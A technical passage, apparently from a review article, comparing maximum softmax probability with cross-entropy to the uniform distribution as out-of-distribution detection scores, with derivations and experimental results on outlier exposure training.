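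Lee and colleagues therefore generated outliers close to the training distribution with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They added a term to the generator's training objective that favored images with a low KL(U‖p). The discriminator kept the images realistic while the extra term moved them away from the known classes, so they should lie near the boundary of the training distribution. Lee and colleagues trained the generator and the classifier in alternation. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the share of LSUN scene photographs detected as OOD rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for an SVHN classifier.

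These gains depended partly on tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues tuned the classifier and GAN separately for each OOD test set. When Hendrycks and colleagues reran the code with its default settings and a single CIFAR-10 model for all the test sets, the average AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and the FPR95, with OOD as the positive class, worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%.

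Lee and colleagues used KL(U‖p) only in training, and detected OOD inputs with MSP and ODIN. But they justified the generator's extra term by treating exp(KL(U‖p)) as an approximation to the density of the training data, which implies that a higher value means more in-distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the loss, apart from the constant log K, but replaced the GAN images with real ones. They also tried H(U;p) as the score at test time, because it takes account of classes with little probability and because the network has learned to give outliers a uniform output, not just a lower maximum. MSP can still be used as the score after training with this loss, as in pytorch-ood's *Outlier Exposure*, an example script for CIFAR-10.

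## Why do the two scores usually agree, and when do they disagree?

MSP uses only the largest probability and H(U;p) uses all of them, but the two usually rank inputs in a similar order because the probabilities sum to one. When the top class has most of the probability, the other classes must have low probabilities, which raise H(U;p). The results below follow directly from the definitions of the two scores, except where a named source has already derived them.

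### An identity linking the two scores

Adding a constant to every logit raises max z, mean z and LSE(z) by the same amount. Since log MSP = max z − LSE(z) and H(U;p) = LSE(z) − mean z, the constant cancels and neither score changes. (The energy score, which uses LSE(z) alone, does change.) We can therefore subtract any reference value from the logits before computing either score. Subtracting the largest logit gives a form of MSP that Liu and colleagues derived:

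log MSP = −LSE(z − max z)

Subtracting the mean logit gives the corresponding form of the other score:

H(U;p) = LSE(z − mean z)

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, give an equivalent expression for KL(U‖p), which is lower by the constant log K. Eliminating LSE(z) from the two formulas leaves

H(U;p) = (max z − mean z) − log MSP

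For the logits 5, 2, 1 and 0, the top logit exceeds the mean by 3 and −log MSP is 0.072, which add up to the earlier value of 3.072.

Because −log MSP lies between 0 and log K, H(U;p) exceeds the gap between the top logit and the mean logit by at most log K. When the classifier is confident, H(U;p) almost equals this gap. Among inputs with the same gap, H(U;p) ranks them in exactly the opposite order to MSP, because log MSP has a minus sign in the identity. The two scores still usually agree because inputs with a higher MSP usually have a larger gap too.

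Both scores also reach their minimum only when the output is uniform, so both detectors treat that output as the most anomalous one possible.

### Two classes: the same detector

With two classes, the output is (m, 1 − m), where m is the MSP and is at least ½. Then

H(U;p) = −½ log(m(1 − m))

For a binary classifier, the product m(1 − m) falls steadily as the MSP, m, rises from ½ to 1, so H(U;p) is a strictly increasing function of MSP. By the theorem of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the two scores are equivalent and have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any data. If an experiment finds a difference between them, the cause must be rounding, a sign error or some other difference in the procedure.

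### More classes: why they still tend to agree

With three or more classes the scores are no longer equivalent, but many changes to the output move both in the same direction.

One such change is to multiply all the logits by the same factor s > 1. Every gap between the top logit and another logit grows, so MSP rises. The derivative of H(U;p) with respect to s, taken at s = 1, is

Σ p_k z_k − mean z

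This is the average logit weighted by probability, minus the plain average. It is positive unless all the logits are equal, because the softmax gives larger logits more weight. Weaker features shrink the logits in roughly this way, as the geometric account of MSP assumes. If the logits of two inputs differ only in scale, both scores rank the input with the larger scale higher.

Another is to move probability from a less likely class to a more likely one. This always raises H(U;p), because it lowers the product of the two probabilities. It raises MSP if the gaining class is already the top one or overtakes it, and otherwise leaves MSP unchanged.

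The second change leads to a test for whether the scores can disagree about two outputs, p and q. The test compares the running totals of each output's probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest. If every running total of p is at least as large as the corresponding total of q, then p *majorizes* q, and neither score can rank p below q. The scores can rank the two outputs in opposite orders only if p has the larger running total at one point in the list and q has the larger at another.

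### How far one score limits the other

Suppose a classifier with K ≥ 3 classes has an MSP of m. The other K − 1 classes share the remaining 1 − m. By Jensen's inequality, the sum of their log-probabilities is largest when they share it equally, so H(U;p) is then at its smallest:

L(m) = −(1/K) [log m + (K − 1) log((1 − m)/(K − 1))]

The derivative of L(m) is (Km − 1)/(K m(1 − m)), which is positive for every m above 1/K, so the minimum possible H(U;p) rises with MSP. A low H(U;p) therefore puts an upper limit on MSP.

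For a given m, H(U;p) usually has no upper limit. If m is above 1/(K − 1), K − 1 classes, including the top one, can hold all the probability without any of them exceeding m. The remaining class can then have a probability arbitrarily close to zero, which makes H(U;p) arbitrarily large. If m is below 1/(K − 1), every class must have a probability of at least 1 − (K − 1)m, so H(U;p) has a maximum. The ranges for ten classes are as follows.

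| MSP | Lowest possible H(U;p) | Highest possible H(U;p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 0.11 | 2.303 | 2.447 |
| 0.50 | 2.671 | no limit |
| 0.90 | 4.060 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 6.123 | no limit |

A ten-class output with an H(U;p) of 2.671 cannot have an MSP above 0.5, but an output with an MSP of 0.5 can have any H(U;p) from 2.671 upwards. The largest disagreements therefore all occur when MSP is moderate but H(U;p) is high because at least one class has almost no probability.

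### A reversal

Consider two outputs of a four-class classifier:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.398, 0.001, 0.001 |
| Running totals | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1 | 0.60, 0.998, 0.999, 1 |
| MSP | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| max z − mean z | 1.46 | 3.30 |
| H(U;p) | 1.82 | 3.81 |

B has the lower MSP, so an MSP detector flags it first, while a detector using H(U;p) flags A first because A has the lower H(U;p). The running totals cross after the first class, as they must when the two scores disagree. In A, the classifier gives one class the highest probability and the other three roughly equal probabilities. In B, it gives two classes nearly equal probabilities and the others almost none.

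Real images produce both patterns. The invented logits in the ODIN example, (9, 8, 0, 0) for a dog and (3, 0, 0, 0) for an unfamiliar image, are modeled on two images that Liang and colleagues examined. At T = 1, MSP wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image higher. H(U;p) ranks them correctly at the same temperature, with scores of 5.06 for the dog and 2.39 for the unfamiliar image.

Liang and colleagues also measured how common the pattern is. For each image, they computed the average gap between the top logit and the others, and the average squared gap. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, when an ID and an OOD image had a similar average gap, the ID image tended to have the larger average squared gap, so its other logits were more spread out. They suggest this happens because some classes share features while others differ greatly. With the average gap held equal, a greater spread tends to lower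 MSP and, by the identity above, raises H(U;p) by exactly as much as it lowers log MSP. At least for these images, the spread therefore tends to make ID and OOD harder to separate with MSP and easier to separate with H(U;p).

The advantage may disappear on near-OOD data. Liang and colleagues trained another DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and compared its outputs for an apple, one of the known classes, and a red pepper, an unknown class. The outputs were very similar, and for both images the second and third largest were close to the largest. An unknown object that resembles several known classes can therefore produce a pattern like B, and neither score would then separate it well from a familiar image.

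### Which ranking is more useful?

Which ranking is better depends on what the detector is meant to catch. For finding wrong predictions, MSP's ranking is more sensible because, if the probabilities are accurate, the prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong for B and only 30% for A. If a skin-lesion classifier splits its probability between a harmless mole and a melanoma, a doctor should see the image, even if the classifier assigns almost no probability to the other conditions on its list.

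Experiments support using MSP to detect misclassified inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* found that simple scores based on the softmax probabilities, including MSP and the generalised entropy score GEN, did this best on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Other kinds of score did better on near-OOD data. Neither finding tests the reversal directly, because the benchmark did not include H(U;p).

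If the aim is to find inputs from outside the known classes, flagging A first is often more sensible, because a photograph of a familiar animal can easily be ambiguous between two similar species without being unfamiliar. This problem with MSP grows with the number of related classes. Suppose a 1,000-class classifier spreads a probability of 0.999 evenly over ten dog breeds and the remaining 0.001 evenly over the other classes. Its MSP is only 0.1, although almost all the probability is on dogs. Another image gets 0.3 for one class and an even spread over the other 999. This second image has the higher MSP, but its H(U;p) is 7.26, barely above the minimum of 6.91, compared with 13.69 for the dog image.

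This advantage depends on the small probabilities being informative. In output B, dividing each of the two smallest probabilities by 100 and adding the difference to the second class raises H(U;p) by about 2.3 and leaves MSP unchanged. A classifier cannot easily learn whether an unlikely class should have a probability of 0.001 or 0.00001, because the class would be correct for very few training inputs in either case.

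*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives evidence that the least likely classes can add noise. Its score, LogitGap, is the top logit minus the average of the others, which ranks inputs in the same order as max z − mean z. The paper found that the lowest logits overlapped substantially between ID and OOD images, and argues that the problem worsens as the number of classes grows. LogitGap therefore averages only the N highest logits. H(U;p) weights each of the K classes by 1/K, so the same noise can affect it, and if a classifier has many irrelevant classes, they get most of the weight.

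### Saturation and rounding

MSP cannot exceed 1, so it changes very little once the classifier is confident. Take ten classes, with nine logits at 0 and the top logit at 12 or 20:

| Top logit | MSP | MSP in 32-bit arithmetic | H(U;p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.999945 | 0.99994 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 1 | 18.0 |

The derivative of MSP with respect to the top logit is m(1 − m), which approaches zero as m approaches 1. The derivative of H(U;p) is m − 1/K, which approaches 0.9 with ten classes, so H(U;p) keeps growing almost linearly with the top logit.

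Compression alone does not harm detection, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image with an MSP of 1.0 and an SVHN image with an MSP of 0.99 to illustrate how little the softmax separates the two. But the CIFAR-10 image still scores higher, so a CIFAR-10 detector ranks this pair correctly.

The harm comes from rounding. When the total probability of the other classes is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, MSP rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit precision, so all such inputs tie. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018), a paper on adversarial examples, proves that once the softmax output has rounded to 1 at limited precision, increasing the top logit no longer changes it.

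*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) measured the effect on image classifiers. The researchers noticed the problem when MSP performed much worse after they stored logits in 16-bit precision to save disk space. Returning to 32 bits did not fully solve it. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images affected by rounding and the AUROC of MSP for separating correct predictions from errors.

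| Classifier | Precision | Affected by rounding | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 16-bit | 41.5% | 92.0% |
| Convolutional network | 32-bit | 1.5% | 93.7% |
| Convolutional network | 64-bit | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Vision transformer | 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer | 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer | 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% |

Rounding lowered the vision transformer's AUROC more because the model was more confident. The drop was nine percentage points in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual default. These figures are for misclassification, but rounding can also give a confident ID input and a slightly less confident OOD input the same score. A comparison that computes H(U;p) from logits and MSP from rounded probabilities may therefore make H(U;p) look better than it is.

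The paper recommends converting the logits to 64-bit precision or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Converting them is the safer choice for a comparison, because a change of temperature can alter the ranking itself. Another solution is to rank inputs by the log-odds of the predicted class:

log(m/(1 − m)) = max z − LSE(the other logits)

The log-odds are a strictly increasing function of MSP, so both give the same detector in exact arithmetic, but the log-odds do not saturate. In the ten-class example, they are 9.80 and 17.80. Taking the logarithm of the softmax output would not help, because the logarithm of a number already rounded to 1 is 0.

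### What happens at very high and very low temperatures

Dividing the logits by a temperature T changes how much each score depends on the different logits. At a high temperature, exp(−(max z − z_k)/T) is approximately 1 − (max z − z_k)/T. Summing over the classes and inverting gives

MSP(T) ≈ (1/K) (1 + (max z − mean z)/T)

As the temperature T grows, the ranking by MSP approaches the ranking by max z − mean z, where z is the vector of logits. Liang and colleagues derived this limit and used it to prove that ODIN's detection error approaches a constant when there is no input perturbation. The next term in their expansion lowers the score of images with a large average squared gap between the largest logit and the others. Raising T shrinks this term, which is how they explain why a higher temperature helps MSP.

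For the other score, let a_k = z_k − mean z. Then

KL(U‖p(T)) = log((1/K) Σ exp(a_k/T))

The first-order terms cancel because the a_k sum to zero. The second-order terms give

KL(U‖p(T)) ≈ Var(z)/(2T²)

where Var(z) is the variance of the K logits, the average of the a_k². At high temperatures, KL(U‖p) and H(U;p) therefore rank inputs by the variance of their logits. KL(p‖U) has the same limit, so the two directions of the divergence, which can disagree at T = 1, agree at high temperatures unless the variances are equal.

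At temperatures close to zero, almost all the probability outside the top class belongs to the class with the second-highest logit, so MSP ranks inputs by the gap between their top two logits. Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution ranks them by the gap between their highest logit and their mean logit, because in the identity for H(U;p) the term max z − mean z grows as 1/T while −log MSP never exceeds log K.

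| Temperature | MSP ranks by | H(U;p) ranks by |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | top logit minus second logit | top logit minus mean logit |
| Very high | top logit minus mean logit | variance of the logits |

Both columns contain the gap between the top logit and the mean logit. At T = 1, H(U;p) is close to this gap for confident outputs, so it ranks them much as MSP does at a high temperature. This is why H(U;p) ranked the dog correctly in the ODIN example without rescaling. The score may capture some of the benefit of ODIN's temperature, but not the benefit of its input perturbation.

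The two high-temperature limits can still disagree. For the logits (4, 0, 0, 0), the gap between the top logit and the mean is 3 and the variance is 3. For (5, 5, 0, 0), the gap is 2.5 and the variance is 6.25. A large second logit reduces the gap by raising the mean, but it can increase the variance.

The LogitGap paper includes a theorem that its score has a false positive rate no higher than MSP's when T is above 2(K − 1). This cannot hold for all data if both detectors have the same true positive rate. In a counterexample with three classes and T = 5, every ID input has the logits (4.9, 0, 0) and every OOD input has the logits (10, 10, 0). The average gap is 4.9 for the ID inputs and 5 for the OOD inputs, so LogitGap wrongly ranks every OOD input above every ID input. MSP at T = 5 is 0.571 for the ID inputs and 0.468 for the OOD inputs, which is the correct order. Any advantage of LogitGap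 over MSP at a high temperature must therefore depend on the data, and it disappears as T grows because the two rankings converge.

### The Rényi family

Information theory has a family of entropies that includes MSP and is closely related to H(U;p). The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(p) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ p_k^α

for any α ≥ 0 other than 1. Raising the probabilities to a large power makes the largest one dominate the sum. Raising them to a power close to zero makes all of them close to 1, so small probabilities count almost as much as large ones. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches the Shannon entropy. As α goes to infinity, it approaches −log max p_k, which is −log MSP.

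As van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, explain, every one of these entropies also measures closeness to the uniform distribution:

H_α(p) = log K − D_α(p‖U)

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, which generalises the KL divergence and equals it at order 1. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) notes that for α > 0 the divergence is zero only when p is uniform, but that at order 0 it is zero for every p without zero entries. A softmax output has no zero entries, so its entropy of order 0 is always log K, which makes it useless as an OOD score.

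The slope at order 0 does carry information. Let f(α) = log Σ p_k^α, so that H_α(p) = f(α)/(1 − α). At α = 0, f equals log K, and its derivative is the average of log p_k, which is −H(U;p). The slope of H_α(p) at order 0 is therefore

f′(0) + f(0) = log K − H(U;p) = −KL(U‖p)

KL(U‖p) is the rate at which the Rényi entropy starts to fall as α increases from 0. Van Erven and Harremoës prove a symmetry relating D_α(p‖U) to D_{1−α}(U‖p), which gives the same result.

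The outputs A and B show how the ranking changes along the family. A higher entropy means a more anomalous output.

| Measure | A | B | More anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at order 0, −KL(U‖p) | −0.430 | −2.426 | A |
| Entropy of order ½ | 1.159 | 0.769 | A |
| Entropy of order 1 (Shannon) | 0.940 | 0.687 | A |
| Entropy of order 2 | 0.654 | 0.657 | B |
| Entropy of order ∞, −log MSP | 0.357 | 0.511 | B |

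The order of A and B reverses just below α = 2. Shannon entropy ranks A and B the same way as H(U;p), but it ranks the earlier pair, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.499, 0.001), the same way as MSP.

An intermediate order is a possible compromise if the small probabilities contain some information but are too noisy for H(U;p). *Rainproof* (2022), which detects OOD inputs to text generators, uses Rényi divergences partly because α controls the influence of the distributions' tails. However, α is another setting to choose, whereas MSP and H(U;p) have none.

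## What does training on outliers do to each score?

Outlier Exposure (OE) trains a classifier on labelled ID inputs and, at the same time, on an auxiliary set of outliers that stand in for the unfamiliar inputs it may meet later. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

E_in[−log p_y] + λ E_out[H(U;p)]

Apart from a constant, this is the loss of Lee and colleagues, with real and varied outliers in place of GAN images. Training directly lowers H(U;p) on outliers, which should score low, and this forces their MSP down too. With ten classes, the minimum H(U;p) is 2.30, and an outlier whose H(U;p) has fallen to 2.40 cannot have an MSP above 0.28.

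### The fine-tuning procedure

Most of the experiments start from a trained classifier. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a wide residual network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They then fine-tuned all of its weights with the OE loss for ten more epochs, starting at a hundredth of the original learning rate. Their text classifiers were small recurrent networks, which they trained normally for five epochs and then fine-tuned for two.

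The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. It was chosen without the test data, using validation outliers made by corrupting ID images, for example by averaging two images or by cutting one into 16 patches and shuffling them.

The outliers for the SVHN and CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. The outliers for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, excluding the 1,000 classes usually used. The text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning was so short that many experiments used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and 50,000 of its images worked almost as well.

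Training with outliers from the start takes longer than fine-tuning with them but usually gives better results. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 with OOD as the positive class was 34.9% for the ordinary network, 9.5% after fine-tuning with outliers and 6.2% for a network trained with them from the start. The classification errors were 5.2%, 5.3% and 4.3% respectively, so training with outliers need not make the network worse at its original task.

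### How much does MSP improve?

The table gives averages over several OOD test sets, which include artificial noise as well as photographs. OOD is the positive class for FPR95.

| ID data | AUROC of MSP before OE | After OE | FPR95 before OE | After OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
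| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

For text, AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% on newsgroup posts, from 82.1% to 99.3% on questions, and from 61.6% to 89.3% on film reviews.

OE also made the predicted probabilities better calibrated. In a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, where every prediction on an OOD image counted as wrong, the CIFAR-10 classifier's calibration error fell from 19.4% to 9.3%. Both classifiers, with and without OE, had a temperature tuned for calibration.

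The averages conceal some near-OOD cases in which OE barely helped:

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC before OE | After OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Places365 | Places69 | 61.5% | 63.1% |

Places69 contains 69 scene categories that are not in Places365. OE trained the network to distinguish scenes from objects, but not familiar scenes from new ones.

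The improvement for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, an apparent exception, may depend heavily on the choice of outliers. The outliers came from Tiny Images, which is also the source of both CIFAR datasets. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with Tiny Images as outliers, AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 87.8% to 94.8%. With OpenImages, a large collection of ordinary photographs, it rose only from 89.6% to 90.0%. The two experiments also used different data augmentation, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

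### Which outliers work?

The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from CIFAR-100, its average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with 30. Further classes barely raised it. In-distribution images with added noise did not work as outliers, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and learned nothing that helped it detect new anomalies.

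Lee and colleagues found that training on a narrow set of outliers can produce an excellent detector of those outliers and little else. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found the same when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers from SVHN as the outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the classifier accepted only 0.03% of SVHN test images. But it accepted an average of 63.7% of images across seven other test sets, almost as many as the 66.4% that a plain classifier accepted on those sets.

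An outlier set can also differ from the ID data in some trivial way, such as having been resized with a different interpolation method. The network can then detect that difference instead of using the content. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the training loss on outliers then dropped to nearly zero, with no benefit on other OOD data. Hendrycks and colleagues ran into a similar problem with text, and had to preprocess the Wikipedia sentences to make them more like the ID text.

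The training outliers don't have to resemble the eventual OOD inputs. For example, an SVHN classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so unlike natural images.

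*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) draws its training and test outliers from separate groups of datasets because similarity between them can inflate results. Image benchmarks don't always separate them as strictly. In *AOE*'s CIFAR-100 experiments, the training outliers came from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets used other Tiny ImageNet classes. After OE, the AUROC was 99.9% on that test set and 76.7% on the other, CIFAR-10, so the average of 88.3% is a poor summary of both.

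### What an ideal classifier would output

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which output minimises the OE loss. Let i(x) and o(x) be the probability densities of ID inputs and training outliers at x, and define

r = i(x) / (i(x) + λ o(x))

This is the probability that x is ID if there are λ outliers for every ID input. Let q_k be the probability that x belongs to class k, given that it is ID. Up to a positive factor, the contribution of x to the expected loss is then

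−r Σ q_k log p_k − (1 − r) Σ (1/K) log p_k = −Σ t_k log p_k

where

t_k = r q_k + (1 − r)/K

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy from t to p, which equals H(t) + KL(t‖p). Only the divergence depends on the network's output, and it reaches zero when p = t. The ideal output is therefore

p_k = r q_k + (1 − r)/K

The ideal classifier mixes its ordinary class probabilities with the uniform distribution, and its output becomes more uniform the more an input resembles the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved this with Lagrange multipliers in their Theorem 2. A real network only approximates this output, and the approximation is least reliable on inputs unlike anything in either training set.

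Substituting the ideal output into the two scores gives

MSP = 1/K + r (max q − 1/K)

H(U;p) = −(1/K) Σ log(r q_k + (1 − r)/K)

For a fixed non-uniform q, MSP rises linearly with r, and H(U;p) rises at an increasing rate because it is strictly convex in r and has its minimum at r = 0, where the output is uniform.

If the class is certain, q is one-hot, giving probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. Both scores then depend only on r and strictly increase with it, so they rank inputs identically.

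| r | MSP | H(U;p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 4.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 6.22 |
| 0.999 | 0.9991 | 8.29 |

When r is close to 1, each tenfold reduction in 1 − r adds about 2.07 to H(U;p) but hardly changes MSP. This doesn't affect the ranking unless MSP rounds to 1.

### When the class is uncertain

The scores can disagree if an ID image is ambiguous. Suppose a ten-class classifier receives one image that is almost certainly ID but could equally well be a cat or a dog, and another that resembles the outliers just as much as it resembles a truck:

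| | Cat or dog | Possible truck |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| q | ½ for each of two classes | 1 for one class |
| Ideal output | 0.496 twice, 0.001 eight times | 0.55 once, 0.05 nine times |
| MSP | 0.496 | 0.55 |
| H(U;p) | 5.67 | 2.76 |

MSP ranks the possible truck as more in-distribution than the cat or dog, while H(U;p) does the opposite. In the ideal output, each class that q rules out has probability (1 − r)/K, which depends only on whether the image is ID. These classes supply eight of the ten terms of H(U;p) for the cat or dog, so ambiguity between two classes does little to lower the score. After ordinary training, the small probabilities may be mostly noise, but the OE loss favors making them informative.

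This is a reason to use H(U;p), a score Hendrycks and colleagues also tried, after OE. But it holds only to the extent that r is a good guide to the OOD inputs the detector encounters.

### Familiar inputs that OE can hurt

Neither score can use r when q is uniform. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin shows a national design, and the other is the same for every country. If the training photographs show each side equally often, a picture of the common side carries no information about the country, so its q is uniform. With poker chips as the outliers, the ideal output is uniform for both the common side and a poker chip. MSP and H(U;p) are then at their minimum for both, although a detector trained to tell coins from chips would easily separate the two.

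Training on outliers may also reduce accuracy on familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, such as photographs of dogs taken in fog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that OE reduced classification accuracy under such changes by over 10% for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Theorem 2 doesn't predict this, because mixing q with the uniform distribution doesn't change the most probable class unless r is exactly 0. A plausible reason for the drop is that a real network, trained to give every class equal probability over a large range of inputs, stops learning the features that would distinguish the classes on those inputs.

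### Is the uniform target necessary?

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared OE with two other ways to learn from the same outliers, both of which estimate r separately. One adds a "background" class to the classifier and gives the outliers that label. The other keeps the ordinary K-class output and adds a binary discriminator, a separate output that learns to tell ID inputs from outliers. The two outputs share all the layers except the last.

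The experiments used matching networks and training schedules in five settings: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with OpenImages and with Tiny Images as outliers, and a nine-class version of ImageNet with the unused classes as outliers. The table gives the average FPR95, with in-distribution data as the positive class, and the value each score would have in an ideal network.

| Method and score | Ideal value of the score | Mean FPR95 |
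|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, MSP | max q | 60.8% |
| OE, MSP | r (max q − 1/K) + 1/K | 19.5% |
| Background class, one minus its probability | r | 19.3% |
| Background class, largest other probability | r max q | 19.6% |
| Shared discriminator alone | r | 18.9% |
| Shared discriminator times MSP of its classifier | r max q | 18.4% |

All the methods that use outliers performed within about a point of each other, and none was best in every setting. The large improvement over the plain classifier therefore seems to come from the outliers rather than from the uniform target.

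The shared features account for part of the improvement. The MSP of the classifier trained alongside the discriminator had a mean FPR95 of 34.9% on its own, although no loss pushed the classifier's output towards the uniform distribution. On CIFAR-100 with OpenImages, however, its FPR95 was 67.2%, about the same as the plain classifier's 67.6%.

Energy training pushes LSE(z) up on ID inputs and down on outliers. Its mean FPR95 in the four CIFAR settings was 24.1%, compared with 23.3% for OE. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal network for this loss has the softmax output q, and that its LSE is an increasing function of r. In that network, all the information about r is in a constant added to every logit. The softmax removes this constant, so neither MSP nor H(U;p) can use it, which makes both scores a poor match for a network trained this way.

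The similar averages conceal a difference between near-OOD and far-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and OpenImages as outliers, the two scores from the background-class network had these false positive rates:

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the background probability | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Largest other probability | 7.5% | 55.2% |

The score in the first row estimates r alone and does better on house numbers, while the score in the second also uses the classifier's confidence and does better on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the shared discriminator had an AUROC of 47.8%, slightly worse than chance, while a plain classifier's MSP reached 76.1%. Near-OOD images like these resemble the ID data far more than they resemble the outliers, so r is high or arbitrary, and most of the useful information is in q. A score that follows r more closely, as H(U;p)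 tends to do in the ideal case, is therefore not necessarily better.

OE has the practical advantage of keeping the classifier's original set of outputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, fine-tuned an existing classifier with the original OE loss and used MSP as the score. The version with an explicit OOD class started from weights pretrained on ImageNet instead, because adding a class to the existing classifier disrupted its features.

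### Does a uniform target go too far?

*AOE* argues that it does, because it ignores an outlier's resemblance to particular classes. The paper calls this over-softening and supports the argument with an upper bound on the separation between ID inputs and outliers. Separation here is the difference between their average MSPs. The bound depends on the mean and variance of the gap between an outlier's top two logits. According to the paper, the bound shows that reducing this gap improves separation at first but harms it later.

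The formula does not support that reading. In the range the proof considers, reducing both the gap and the variance raises every term involving the outliers, apart from an unspecified remainder. MSP is also never below 1/K, so for given outputs on ID inputs, uniform outputs on the outliers produce the greatest possible separation. If a uniform target does harm, it must be because the same weights also process other inputs. The target could make the network less confident on ID images, or teach it features that are less useful for OOD inputs outside the training outliers.

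Whether it does so is an empirical question. *AOE* replaces the loss on outliers by

D(p(T), U) + D(p, p(T))

where D is a divergence such as KL and p(T) is the network's output at temperature T. The second term pulls the output towards its own softened version, and the first keeps that version close to uniform. The researchers kept the learned T between 1 and 10, and it usually settled between 1.5 and 2 before falling again towards the end of training. One variant updates T and the weights in turn. The other updates them jointly, in which case the first term also acts on the weights, so some pull towards uniform remains.

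The table gives FPR95, with ID as the positive class, for a ResNet-18 and the joint variant. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| ID data | OOD data | Plain MSP | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
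| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE is better than ordinary OE in every row, mostly by two or three points. The abstract reports slightly larger gains in two of the six rows because it takes the better variant each time. Ordinary OE achieved little on ImageNet-200. Its AUROC on the far-OOD data was 88.2%, below the 90.1% of plain MSP, and AOE reached only 89.2%.

The one large gain, on CIFAR-100 with far-OOD data, is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Most of it comes from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, while each of the other three datasets improved by less than four points. On a wide residual network, the average fell only from 36.3% to 35.0%. In a control experiment, giving outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about what the outliers resemble, reduced FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%, more than half of AOE's improvement. Random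 soft labels did not help on the far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, so they can't explain all of the benefit, but a good part of it may come from not requiring a uniform output.

### Other targets and cleaner outliers

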